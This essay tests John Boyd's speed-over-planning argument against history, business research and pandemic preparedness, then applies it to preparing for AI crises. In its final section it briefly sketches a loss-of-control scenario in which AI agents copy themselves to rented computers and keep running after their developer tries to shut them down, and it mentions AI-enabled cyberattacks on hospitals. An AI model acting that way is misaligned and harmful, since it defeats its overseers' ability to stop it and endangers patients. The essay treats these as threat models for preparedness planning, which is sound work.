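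Pilots' claims are a poor guide to enemy losses. *Trends in Air to Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) compares claims with actual losses for December 1950 to July 1951. F-86 pilots claimed 45 Soviet-flown MiGs, but the Soviets lost 19. Soviet pilots claimed 37 F-86s, but the Americans lost 14. Dividing American claims by American losses gives a kill ratio of 3.2 to 1, while actual losses on both sides give 1.4 to 1.

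### Who was flying the MiGs

Dildy and Thompson also broke down the results by opponent. Against two elite Soviet divisions, the Americans shot down 1.4 MiGs for each F-86 they lost. Against all other Soviet, Chinese and North Korean units, they shot down 9.07 MiGs per loss. The Soviets replaced whole units at once, so when the elite divisions left early in 1952, the inexperienced pilots who took over had no veterans to learn from.

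Writers who accept a high kill ratio also tend to credit the pilots. Taylor, in *MIG Operations in Korea*, accepts the figure of 10 to 1 and attributes it partly to earlier combat experience and an excellent gunsight. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* gives about 8 to 1 and credits better training.

The F-86 had other equipment that Boyd's explanation leaves out. Werrell describes a radar gunsight that measured the distance to the target and suits that squeezed a pilot's waist and legs to stop him blacking out in tight turns, neither of which the MiG pilots had. Werrell also mentions a better defroster, which kept the canopy clear when a pilot dived from high altitude into humid air. The defroster does support Boyd's point about observation, because frost on the canopy would have blocked the pilot's view.

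Some MiGs were lost without a contest of manoeuvres. In 1952 and 1953, American pilots reported 56 MiGs falling into spins, and in 35 of those cases the enemy pilot bailed out or crashed. Robinson blames the aircraft's design, although a pilot under attack is presumably more likely to push his aircraft past its limits. Americans also waited above Chinese airfields and attacked MiGs as they took off or landed. According to the Russian historian Igor Seidov, such attacks accounted for almost half the MiGs that two Soviet divisions lost between January and August 1952. One American, Dolph Overton, shot down five MiGs in four days, mainly because he had first gone to a radar station to work out where they lined up to land.

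Dildy and Thompson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the result cycle time could explain. If the two sides had been equal, MiGs would have made up 50 of every 100 aircraft they lost to each other. They made up 58 against the elite Soviet divisions and 85 overall. Everything that helped the Americans against well-trained opponents therefore accounts for about 8 of the 35 extra MiGs, a little under a quarter. The F-86's faster cycle can explain only part of that, because the gunsight and the suits helped too.

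This estimate may be too low. The MiG climbed and accelerated better, so some of the benefit of the F-86's quick changes of manoeuvre may have gone to offsetting that advantage. The F-86's controls also improved during the war, which may have contributed to the later American successes. An inexperienced pilot probably takes longer to understand what he sees, so training probably worked partly by shortening the pilot's cycle. Nobody timed the pilots, so the size of this effect is unknown. But if Cleaver's figures are right, there was hardly any American advantage to explain.

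The Vietnam War offers a cleaner comparison, because the US Navy and Air Force flew largely the same fighter, the F-4. In 1969 the Navy opened a school where pilots practised against instructors who imitated MiGs. By the usual figures, Navy pilots shot down about 2.4 MiGs for each aircraft they lost to MiGs before the school opened, and about 12 afterwards. The Air Force made no comparable change at the time, and its ratio stayed near 2. These ratios have some of the same problems as the Korean ones, but they suggest that practice can matter more than cockpit design.

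### France in 1940

Boyd recalled in the 1977 interview that the first history of the fall of France he picked up described the French army as uncertain, confused and disordered. He felt he could have written the passage himself.

Germany attacked the Netherlands and Belgium on 10 May 1940, and the Allies sent their best mobile troops north to meet the attack. The main German armoured force came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes instead. It crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. Germany won with about 2,400 tanks against the Allies' 4,200, according to the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*.

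Parts of the campaign fit Boyd's account closely. On the evening of 13 May, French gunners near Sedan fled because they believed German tanks were almost upon them, though none had yet crossed the river. French commanders ordered a counterattack that evening, but their troops attacked only the next morning, after German tanks had arrived. In *The Fall of France* (2003), the historian Julian Jackson describes French commanders who waited in fixed posts behind the front for a fuller picture of the battle. Senior German officers were often at the front and could decide on the spot.

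But the French picture of the campaign was wrong before the fighting started. Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, expected the main attack to come through Belgium and had committed a large part of his reserve to the far north. The Germans had originally planned to attack much as he expected. They kept postponing the offensive through the winter, and in January an officer carrying part of the plan crash-landed in Belgium. They did not decide to make their main attack through the Ardennes until February.

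The American historian Ernest May stresses in *Strange Victory* (2000) how carefully the Germans then tested the idea. In their war games, an intelligence officer played the French commander and responded as slowly as he thought the real one would. The Germans had therefore planned for the slow French reaction that impressed Boyd.

The Germans were also lucky. Their vehicles jammed the Ardennes roads for days, and Allied pilots reported long columns, but commanders discounted the reports and did not send a major air attack. Frieser argues that Germany had no settled doctrine of lightning war and improvised much of the campaign. The high command twice tried to stop the tanks on their way to the Channel, but General Heinz Guderian, whose corps had crossed at Sedan, found ways to keep going. This improvisation supports Boyd's emphasis on initiative and is a reason not to give the plan all the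 credit.

The fighting in Belgium helps separate the effect of speed from that of surprise. On 14 and 15 May, two German armoured divisions attacked the French at Gembloux, where the French had expected to fight, and were held off. The Germans used much the same methods as at Sedan. The comparison is imperfect, because the troops at Gembloux were better than the reservists at Sedan, but it suggests that German speed was most effective against an army that expected the attack elsewhere. The French might have recovered from that mistake if the Germans had moved more slowly. The Germans could exploit it so fully because they had spent months preparing to do so.

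### What the German generals told Boyd

Boyd learned much of what he knew about German methods from German generals and from writers who trusted them. After the war these generals had reputations to protect, and they could blame Hitler for the defeats. Robinson charged in *The Blind Strategist* that their memoirs were dishonest and that manoeuvre warfare is based on them. He thought Boyd accepted the accounts innocently at first but then ignored and misrepresented the evidence against them.

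Brown concedes much of this, including that the memoirs were self-serving. He considers Robinson's chapters debunking German and British myths the strongest in the book. He also grants that two of the generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, contradicted many of the assumptions that Boyd's circle put to them in 1979 and 1980.

Brown rejects Robinson's charge of deliberate deception, which he says required much stronger evidence than a charge of poor history. He argues that Robinson often treated the opinions of Boyd's associate William Lind as Boyd's own. Brown also counted the names Boyd mentioned in a 1989 recording of "Patterns of Conflict". Liddell Hart, who Robinson thinks misled Boyd, came up 6 times, compared with 37 for Sun Tzu and 46 for the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz.

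The count shows that Boyd did not rely much on Liddell Hart's theories, but it is little evidence about his use of German testimony. In the same recording, Boyd named the interview with the German field marshal Gerd von Rundstedt as one of the few good things in Liddell Hart's book, so he accepted Rundstedt's testimony even though he rejected Liddell Hart. Robinson's criticism of the sources therefore holds up better than his accusation about Boyd's motives.

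The memoirs now matter less as evidence about 1940, because Frieser worked largely from wartime records and still found that German commanders acted faster than French ones. The memoirs did more to support the idea that the generals had a reliable method that other armies could learn and use to win.

### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A US-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces in January 1991, launched a ground attack on 24 February and stopped 100 hours later, after freeing Kuwait. General Charles Krulak, commandant of the Marine Corps, later called Boyd an architect of the victory and wrote that the Iraqi army had collapsed morally and intellectually.

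The coalition did get inside Iraq's loop in one respect. It encouraged Iraqi commanders to expect a landing from the sea and a frontal attack into Kuwait, while two army corps moved far to the west and advanced through the desert. Without aircraft to look for these corps, the Iraqis had little chance of correcting their mistake in time.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition spent more than five months assembling its forces and planning the attack. Before the ground war, its aircraft bombed Iraqi troops, supplies and communications for 38 days. Its tank crews had thermal sights that worked through darkness and smoke, and satellite navigation let them cross open desert. Stillion and Perdue note that its air forces were better as well as larger. Boyd would have seen the bombing as a way to stretch out the opponent's time, and it probably did slow Iraqi decisions. It also destroyed tanks and persuaded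 many soldiers to desert. Because the coalition was both stronger and faster, its victory cannot show that a faster side beats a stronger one.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle pointed out in a 1996 article, "Victory Misunderstood", that parts of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, kept fighting. They still lost heavily and did very little damage. Biddle attributed this to the combination of American technology and Iraqi mistakes, such as preparing positions badly and not posting troops forward to give warning. If he is right, the coalition could win these battles against an enemy that wasn't paralysed.

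The coalition also had trouble keeping up with events. The Marines advanced into Kuwait faster than expected, and commanders brought the main western attack forward by about 15 hours. But the Iraqis were soon retreating, and much of the Republican Guard escaped before the western force could cut it off. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, in *The Generals' War* (1995), blame commanders for not adjusting the plan enough to the Marines' success. Faster adaptation would have helped the coalition, even though it already had the better plan.

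Both admirers and critics of manoeuvre warfare claim the 1991 Gulf War victory for their side. The Past's review of Robinson's book *The Blind Strategist* credits General Norman Schwarzkopf, who overruled his subordinate Frederick Franks's plan for the ground attack, and complains about the harm done by "armchair theorists". According to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Robinson thinks that American manoeuvre warfare was really attrition in practice.

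It is unclear whether the US Army was following Boyd. Holm (2021), in *An Alternate Portrait of Ruin*, compared Boyd's briefings with the Army manuals of 1982 and 1986. The manuals shared many of Boyd's concepts, which their writers could also have found in older military theory, but they did not include the OODA loop, so the Army's victory with them did not test it. The Marines' performance is a better test because their 1989 manual drew directly on Boyd, but much of the opposition they met came from poorly supplied conscripts.

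### Spiller's objections

Roger Spiller, the Army historian whose critique Boyd annotated in the early 1980s, objected more broadly that a duel between aircraft was a poor model for war on land. A fighter pilot observes, decides and acts for himself, and one mistake can kill him within seconds. An army can dig in, retreat or bring up reserves while its commanders work out what has happened.

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its army surprised the Soviet command, moved faster than it could respond and captured whole armies. By Boyd's argument, the Soviet Union should have collapsed, and for some weeks German generals thought it had. But in August Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that he had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. The Soviet Union survived its confusion because it had space and reserves, which are part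 of a country's capacity to adapt but do not depend on fast decisions.

Spiller also objected that Boyd chose examples to fit his theory. Boyd's treatment of two hostage rescues shows the problem. He used the 1976 Israeli raid on Entebbe, Uganda, which freed about 100 hostages, as an example of speed. He used the failed American attempt in Iran four years later as an example of rigid control from above. Both raids were planned in detail and depended on surprise. Boyd may have been right about each, but he already knew how they had ended when he explained them. A fair test would also include fast sides that lost, such as Germany after 1941.

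Spiller's third complaint was that the enemy disappears from view. The air war over Korea is a good example. The MiG pilots' main job was to stop American bombers, not to win dogfights, and they forced the large B-29s to fly at night. On most days they chose not to fight the F-86s. China also rotated as many units as possible through the war, accepting losses to gain experience, and built a large jet air force within four years. The ratio of losses measures none of this. The complaint is less fair to Boyd's later briefings, in which he paid more attention to what each side needs from its allies and surroundings.

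Another review, The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*, agrees with Robinson that manoeuvre warfare cannot be the key to every future conflict, because wars differ too much. It still considers many parts of Boyd's theory useful to military professionals.

### Hundreds of battles instead of three

A researcher can reduce the problem of hand-picked examples by studying many battles. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle complained that the study of war had a weak empirical foundation. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that he sorted existing theories of victory into those based on numbers, technology and *force employment*, the way an army uses what it has.

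A country's material resources predict the winner of a battle no better than a coin toss, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010). The political scientist Michael Beckley studied 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that the best single predictor was income per person.

Speed may explain some of these results, but they don't show that it does. The databases rarely record how long each side took to respond to events, so researchers cannot use them to compare fast armies with slow ones. If numbers fail to predict the winner, training, terrain, planning or luck could be the reason. Beckley's finding is just as ambiguous, because a rich country can afford education, training and good equipment, all of which might help whether or not they make its army faster.

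The coin-toss result may also understate the value of strength. Suppose weaker armies usually retreat, and fight only when a river or a surprise makes the odds about even. The data would then omit the retreats and show the stronger side winning about half the battles, even though strength mattered in every one.

Biddle's own explanation was force employment. He argued in *Military Power* that by 1914 firepower was too lethal for large bodies of troops to cross open ground and survive. The armies that did well learned to spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while other groups fired to protect them. This requires junior leaders to act on their own judgement, as Boyd wanted. But moving from cover to cover is slower than rushing forward, so the army that performs best in Biddle's account is not necessarily the faster one.

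Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70 per cent of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. Starting a war is different from having a short cycle time, and a government can lose a war for political reasons even if its army fights well. Still, the side that starts a war usually chooses the moment and has a plan ready. If an early lead compounded as Boyd predicted, one would expect that side to have won more often since 1945.

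Historians could test the effect of speed more directly by working out each side's response times before looking at who won. Many headquarters kept war diaries in which staff noted when reports arrived and when orders went out.

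## Planning and adaptation compared in firms and emergencies

Response times are easier to study in companies than in armies, because researchers can ask managers when a question first came up and when they settled it, while a historian would have to search an army's war diaries. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer makers this way in 1984 and 1985, when the industry's technology and competitors were both changing quickly. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each firm's top team and reconstructed the history of one or two major decisions.

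### Fast and slow computer firms

Four of the firms took 2.8 months on average to make a major decision, such as whether to develop a new product, while the other four took 14 months. Eisenhardt found that the fast teams usually looked at more information and more options than the slow ones. Earlier researchers had assumed that fast teams save time by limiting both.

Fast teams also tracked current figures, checking orders, stock, cash and engineering schedules every day or every week. Slow teams had few such figures, and one team, which Eisenhardt calls Omicron, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. She suggests that executives who constantly watch current figures develop an intuition for the business and can react without long study. Boyd made much the same claim about orientation.

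The fast teams also planned. A firm she calls Zap learned from its cash model that it would soon run short of money. Its executives negotiated with several possible partners at once while arranging bank credit and preparing to sell shares to the public, and they agreed on milestones that would trigger the share sale. They had prepared for their first choice of partner to withdraw, so when it did, they quickly made a deal with the second. The whole decision took three months. Executives at a slower firm, Presidential, worked on one product option for nine months, and when it collapsed they needed another five to find a replacement.

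The fast firms did better afterwards. Sales at one of them rose by 500 per cent, while one slow firm went bankrupt and another lost 30 per cent of its sales. Two of the fast firms were struggling at the time of the study, so their speed was not simply a result of earlier success. But the study covered only eight firms, and Eisenhardt drew her conclusions from the same cases she used to support them. She calls the evidence on performance tenuous and warns that an impulsive chief executive could make fatal errors just as quickly. Later research has produced conflicting results on whether fast decisions are better.

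### Planning in hundreds of firms

Management scholars argued for years over whether firms in unstable markets should plan. Igor Ansoff defended formal planning, while Henry Mintzberg preferred *incrementalism*, in which a firm changes its strategy in small steps as it learns. In *Learning to plan and planning to learn*, Brews and Hunt (1999) examined how 656 firms planned and concluded that good planning includes both formal planning and incrementalism. Firms in unstable settings were better at planning than firms in stable ones, and more willing to change their plans. In *Strategic Planning in Unstable Environments*, Brews and Purohit (2007) surveyed 886 firms and found that firms planned more in more unstable environments.

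Firms in changing markets continue to plan, which may suggest that planning is useful there, but they may be mistaken or may plan because instability makes them nervous. Brews and Hunt also found that planning was linked to a firm's performance only after at least four years. Managers may need time to learn how to plan, but firms that have planned for four years have also survived that long, and those that failed sooner have dropped out of the comparison.

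In 31 studies of companies and public bodies published by 2017, the average correlation between strategic planning and performance was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, about 57 per cent of organisations that plan more than most would also perform better than most, compared with 50 per cent if planning and performance were unrelated. The link was strongest when researchers judged performance by whether organisations achieved their goals, and weakest when they judged it by efficiency. It was about as strong in the public sector as in the private sector.

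The true figure may be lower. Many of the studies asked the same managers about both planning and performance, and managers who are pleased with their organisation may rate both highly. Studies that used separate sources found weaker links. One of two statistical tests also suggested that journals had published too many positive results. *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2023) is larger, covering 183 samples of firms, 84 of them new to such reviews. It also found that planning was associated with better performance. According to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), the link has stayed stable over time but is stronger in manufacturing.

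These correlations don't show that planning causes success. A profitable firm can afford a planning department, and competent managers may plan well and also do everything else well. Even if planning does help, the studies don't compare it with spending the same money on adaptive capacity. Their measures of strategic planning also include studying the firm's surroundings, which Boyd would have called observation and orientation. The studies mostly cover ordinary business, where a firm usually has a year or two to replace a bad plan.

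### Improvising in a disaster

Emergency services rarely have that long. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, boats carried several hundred thousand people away from Lower Manhattan within a day, though nobody had planned an evacuation by water on that scale. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who interviewed many participants for *American Dunkirk* (2016), describe ferry crews, tugboat captains and the Coast Guard working out where to land, whom to take and how to direct the traffic. They already had piers, fuel and trained crews, and they knew the harbour, the boats and often one another.

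The city also lost its emergency operations centre when the building that housed it, next to the twin towers, collapsed in the afternoon. Within days, officials had set up a new one at Pier 92 on the Hudson River. Kendra and Wachtendorf (2003) treat this as an example of resilience that depended on people and relationships more than on the lost building. Planning for a different emergency also helped. The city had been due to hold a biological attack exercise at the same pier on 12 September, so officials already knew the site and had equipment there.

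Improvisation can also fail because other people don't understand it. In August 1949 a crew of firefighters fled up a slope from a grass fire at Mann Gulch in Montana. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, set fire to the grass in front of him, lay down in the burnt patch and shouted to his men to join him. None did. The men had never heard of an escape fire, and lighting one must have looked mad to them. Dodge survived because the main fire had nothing left to burn where he lay, but 13 of the 16 men on the slope died. In 1993 the organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that the crew had stopped functioning as a group and could no longer make sense of what was happening.

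Dodge invented a good response in seconds. The problem was that his men had not seen the technique before, not that he decided too slowly. The two cases can't show how often improvisation works, because writers choose to write about remarkable disasters.

### Scoring countries before a pandemic

COVID-19 allowed a broader comparison, because researchers had scored nearly every country's preparations just before it began. The American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, based on 140 questions on topics such as laboratories, emergency plans and hospitals. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

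Countries' results in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic did not match this ranking. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, which shared 35th place in the world on the index, came first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries with better index scores tended to do worse.

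This comparison has serious faults. Abbey and colleagues gave recoveries as much weight as deaths. In their data, New Zealand's recovery rate is 124 per cent, which is impossible, and the United Kingdom's is under 0.5 per cent, which presumably reflects poor record-keeping. Abbey and colleagues also acknowledge that recovery rates depend on when the virus arrived.

In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) looked at how soon countries detected their first COVID-19 case. The number of travellers arriving from infected Chinese cities explained most of the differences, and preparedness scores explained very little. The scores did not predict deaths up to July 2020 either. The death rate was about 10 per cent higher for each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over, so a country with ten points more would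 have about 2.6 times the deaths per person.

Rich countries tend to have both old populations and high preparedness scores, so age could make preparation look harmful. They also count their dead more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* puts the worldwide death toll at three or more times the reported figure. A country that tests few people and records the cause of few deaths can appear to have had few COVID-19 deaths even if it had many.

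Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. To deal with poor counting, they used *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what a country would normally expect, for 2020 and 2021. To deal with age, they divided the excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country with 1,800 excess deaths, compared with 1,000 deaths calculated from American rates, has a ratio of 1.8.

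Before the age correction, the correlation between preparedness and deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to lose fewer people. Allowing for income weakened the link but did not remove it. Timing also mattered, and the first studies had judged countries after only a few months. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that the correlation between preparedness and deaths per person in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom went from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

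The corrected result, however, depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Many countries lack reliable death records, so researchers estimate their excess deaths with models. Ledesma and colleagues found the link with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but not with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the team had also helped to produce the index. Their conclusion that the data confirm the value of preparedness is stronger than their results allow.

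Their breakdown of the index bears more directly on planning and adaptation:

| What the index scored | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Exercises to practise the plans | −0.12 |
| Real-time surveillance | −0.12 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Effectiveness of government | −0.60 |

The figures for exercises and surveillance are too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers scored the index from public documents, and it is easier to check whether a government has published a plan than whether its staff can carry it out, so these results don't show that planning helps and practice doesn't. The strong result for effective government is also ambiguous, since a capable government might write better plans, adapt faster, or do both.

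In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 59 countries until 2024. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link faded when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. Much of what the index measured may therefore have been wealth and stable institutions. Of its six categories, only early detection and a country's general social and political conditions were clearly linked to deaths in 2021. This mildly supports investing in sensing, though Ledesma and colleagues found little benefit from real-time surveillance in their larger group of countries.

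The index also predicted outcomes poorly for islands. Higher scores were associated with fewer age-adjusted excess deaths in non-island countries, but not in islands. Islands can close their borders more easily than most countries, and that one advantage may have outweighed many of the preparations the index scores.

### How South Korea came to have tests early

South Korea, ninth on the index, did about as well as its score implied. By 15 May 2020 it had recorded 5 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with 260 in the United States. This was partly due to quick testing, which it had failed to achieve five years earlier.

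In May 2015 a single traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, into South Korea. It spread mainly in hospitals and infected 186 people. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* gives the number of deaths as 36, while *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* gives 38. The latter attributes 83 per cent of transmissions to "superspreaders", people who each infect many others, so finding them early matters a great deal.

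South Korea had prepared for epidemics before MERS arrived. Its disease control agency had had a division for public health crises since 2007. But MERS was not on the legal list of infectious diseases when it arrived, according to *Infectious disease-related laws*, and government auditors later found that investigators had started tracing infections too late and stopped too early.

Testing was slow to expand as well. At first, the disease control agency's laboratory did every test. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* describes how 17 local government laboratories joined in on 30 May, five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. In early June, testing kept increasing even though patient numbers were already falling, because the laboratories had not been able to keep up with demand.

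After the outbreak, the government added two clauses to the regulations under its Medical Device Act. In a public health emergency, the head of the disease control agency could now ask the drug safety regulator to let laboratories use a test kit without the usual examination. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* notes that the clauses covered only devices such as test kits, whereas the equivalent American law also covered drugs and vaccines.

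In January 2020, after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence, South Korean officials began working with the country's biotechnology companies on tests. They opened the emergency procedure before the end of the month. Laboratories could use the first authorised kits on 4 February, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*, though *COVID-19 in South Korea* dates the first approval to 7 February. The country had only a few cases at the time. It could soon do more than 15,000 tests a day, and it eventually had 633 testing sites, including drive-through clinics.

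The speed depended on preparation. Officials already had the legal power to approve test kits quickly, companies knew how to make them, and laboratories and staff could use them. The clauses granting that power applied to emergencies in general, so their drafters did not need to foresee COVID-19, only that an unfamiliar disease would require tests in a hurry, which was not difficult after 2015.

South Korea's advantage was testing early rather than testing huge numbers of people. By mid-May, South Korea had done 14 tests per thousand people and the United States 32, according to figures that Abbey and colleagues collected. But South Korea had done about 66 tests for every case it found, and the United States about 8. Countries counted tests in different ways, so these ratios are rough, but the gap is large. In a small outbreak, health workers can test most of each patient's contacts and isolate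 those who are infected. This becomes much harder once thousands of infections have gone unnoticed.

Emergency powers alone don't guarantee such speed. The United States' broader law dated from 2004. In February 2020 the government's own test kits proved faulty, and once it had declared an emergency, other laboratories needed authorisation to use their own tests. This procedure was meant to speed up access to tests, but it delayed some of them. The regulator relaxed the requirement on 29 February.

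Quick testing was only one of several reasons for South Korea's low death toll. The country also traced patients' contacts intensively, and people who remembered MERS were willing to wear masks and follow advice. *COVID-19 in South Korea* adds that many experts there thought the preparations since 2015 had been inadequate, partly because the government had not built the specialised hospitals they wanted. South Korea was also fortunate that COVID-19 resembled MERS, because its two clauses would have helped less against a disease that was easy to diagnose but needed a new drug.

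### How often a plan has to fit

The numbers in this example are invented. An emergency causes 10 units of harm a day until someone stops it. An organisation with a plan that fits the emergency stops it in 2 days, so the harm is 20 units. An organisation with adaptive capacity but no plan takes 5 days, so the harm is 50 units. An organisation with neither takes 12 days, as does one with only a plan that doesn't fit, so the harm in both cases is 120 units.

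If the plan fits with probability *p*, the average harm is 20*p* + 120(1 − *p*). This is below 50 only if *p* is greater than (120 − 50) / (120 − 20), or 0.7. An organisation that must choose between the two should therefore use the plan only if it expects the plan to fit more than 70 per cent of the time.

This threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Situation | Harm if the plan fits | Harm if it doesn't | Harm with adaptive capacity alone | The plan is better if it fits more often than |
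|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 20 | 120 | 50 | 70% |
| Staff lose 3 extra days following the wrong plan | 20 | 150 | 50 | 77% |
| Harm starts at 10 units a day and doubles every 3 days | 25 | 649 | 94 | 89% |
| Staff also have adaptive capacity, and drop a wrong plan after 3 days | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50% |
| Staff also have adaptive capacity, and drop a wrong plan after 1 day | 20 | 60 | 50 | 25% |

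A plan is the fastest response when it fits. But when harm grows rapidly, the plan has to be more reliable, because one that doesn't fit leaves the organisation with 649 units of harm instead of 94.

Combining a plan with adaptive capacity makes the largest difference. A plan that fits only 30 per cent of the time is a bad choice on its own, but it is worth adding if staff can recognise within a day that it doesn't fit. Staff will notice this sooner if the planners write down what they expected. The last two rows leave out the cost of writing the plan, and an organisation that cuts its training budget to pay for planners may lose the adaptive capacity that the combination depends on.

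Preparing a measure that takes a long time to put in place can prevent more harm than having a plan that fits the emergency perfectly. Suppose nobody can stop the harm without test kits, and legalising their use takes 30 days. An organisation that starts on the law when the emergency begins will suffer at least 300 units of harm, however well it improvises or the rest of its plan fits. With the law already in place, an organisation with adaptive capacity suffers 50. Having the law in place therefore prevents at least 250 units of harm, while a perfectly fitting plan prevents only 30 more than adaptive capacity does.

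Even if only one emergency in five needed the law, it would save an average of 50 units per emergency. A government can justify such a measure without accurately predicting the next emergency, as long as the measure would be useful in enough possible emergencies. It must also know which preparations would take too long to make during an emergency. Writing two clauses into a regulation may take an afternoon, but getting ministries to agree on them and companies ready to use them can take years.

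## The case for fast sensing and adaptation in an AI crisis

South Korean officials knew what to change in their regulations because they had just learned from MERS what they lacked. Governments preparing for an AI crisis have had only smaller incidents to learn from. An *AI crisis* is an event involving AI that threatens severe harm and forces officials to act within hours, days or weeks, before they fully understand it.

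An AI crisis could be a *loss of control*, in which an AI system operates outside human control and control is hard or impossible to regain. For example, AI agents might copy themselves to rented computers and keep working after their developer tries to shut them down. Another possibility is a large cyberattack, in which criminals use AI to find flaws in common software and break into hundreds of hospitals in one night. The crisis could also be a sudden jump in capabilities, with a company discovering that its newest model can do months of weapons research in a day. The model hasn't hurt anyone yet, but the company and the government have to decide quickly who may use it and how to protect it from theft.

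The case for favouring speed over plans has four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee when an AI crisis will come or what form it will take.
2. A plan for the wrong form wastes effort and may mislead the people who follow it.
3. Good sensing and a general capacity to respond help in most forms.
4. The next unit of money or staff time should therefore go to sensing and response, not to more plans.

### Sentinel and the reserve team

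Sentinel, a small non-profit whose forecasters look for early signs of global catastrophes, comes closest to accepting all four. Its founders, under the user names rai and NunoSempere (2025), argue in *Sentinel* that AI will make dangers more common and that OODA loops will have to speed up to make any difference. They think too little money goes to work that assumes little about the future and responds to events as they happen.

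By November 2025, Sentinel had five part-time forecasters, software that scans news and social media, and a weekly brief with 3,936 subscribers, about seven times as many as a year earlier. Its forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.18, where 0 is perfect and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. The founders admit they have no obvious benchmark for this score, because they don't select questions by difficulty.

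Sentinel's founders have had more trouble with the response half of the project. They modeled it on VaccinateCA, a group of volunteers who phoned pharmacies during the COVID-19 pandemic and published which ones had vaccine to spare. Sentinel had about ten people in reserve for such work in 2024, but gave it less attention in 2025 because it lacked money. It had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget and put this into leadership, software, forecasting and publicity. The founders still wanted $425,000: $130,000 for a system to alert volunteers, $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response, $100,000 to spend within a day of a crisis and $45,000 for three drills. On its website, Sentinel lists nine members of the response team and calls the team "somewhat inactive".

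Sentinel therefore has people who observe and orient every week, but few who are ready to act. This suggests that donors find forecasts easier to support than people waiting for an emergency, perhaps because forecasters have something to show for each week's work. It doesn't prove that a response team would fail.

An earlier proposal, from researchers who had modelled the COVID-19 pandemic and advised governments, was for a reserve team designed to cost little between crises. The researchers had been short of managers, and thought their group worked only because its core members already knew one another. They wanted 30 to 50 reservists, each at least 90 per cent likely to drop other work at two days' notice, and an organisation that already had legal status and a bank account. The reservists would train together for one or two weeks a year. Ten days' training for 40 people takes 400 working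 days a year, less than two full-time jobs, while keeping all 40 on permanent standby would take more than 20 times as many. The 90 per cent figure is optimistic, though, because the reservists' employers would probably need them in the same crisis.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have made similar lists for *crunch time*, the last months or years before AI transforms the world. They suggest gaining access to the leading companies, learning useful subjects early, practising with new AI tools and working out how much rest they need. One proposed drills in which a team tries to finish two months' work in a week. Another warned that researchers could waste much of crunch time arguing about whether it had begun.

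Nearly everything on these lists has to be in place before the crisis. Even Sentinel's head of response would spend quiet periods writing playbooks and negotiating agreements with partners. Supporters of speed and supporters of planning both want to prepare, but they disagree about how specific the preparations should be.

### An unknown date and a partly known form

The philosopher Toby Ord supports the part of the first premise about timing. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he estimates that AI able to take over the world, if its goals were wrong, is as likely to arrive before 2038 as after it, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years. He also cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimates imply that AI as good as top experts at nearly every mental task has a 28 per cent chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent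 during the one after that and 24 per cent later. On those estimates, a plan that relied on the officials and companies of the most likely term would have about a one-in-three chance of having the right ones in place.

Ord doesn't conclude that governments should wait and react, because he expects the uncertainty to last until events are already happening, when only "the most knee-jerk responses" will be left. He also defends slow projects such as writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving sooner at one in five, so writing one keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. An uncertain date is a reason both to prepare for an early crisis and to start work that will help only if the crisis comes late.

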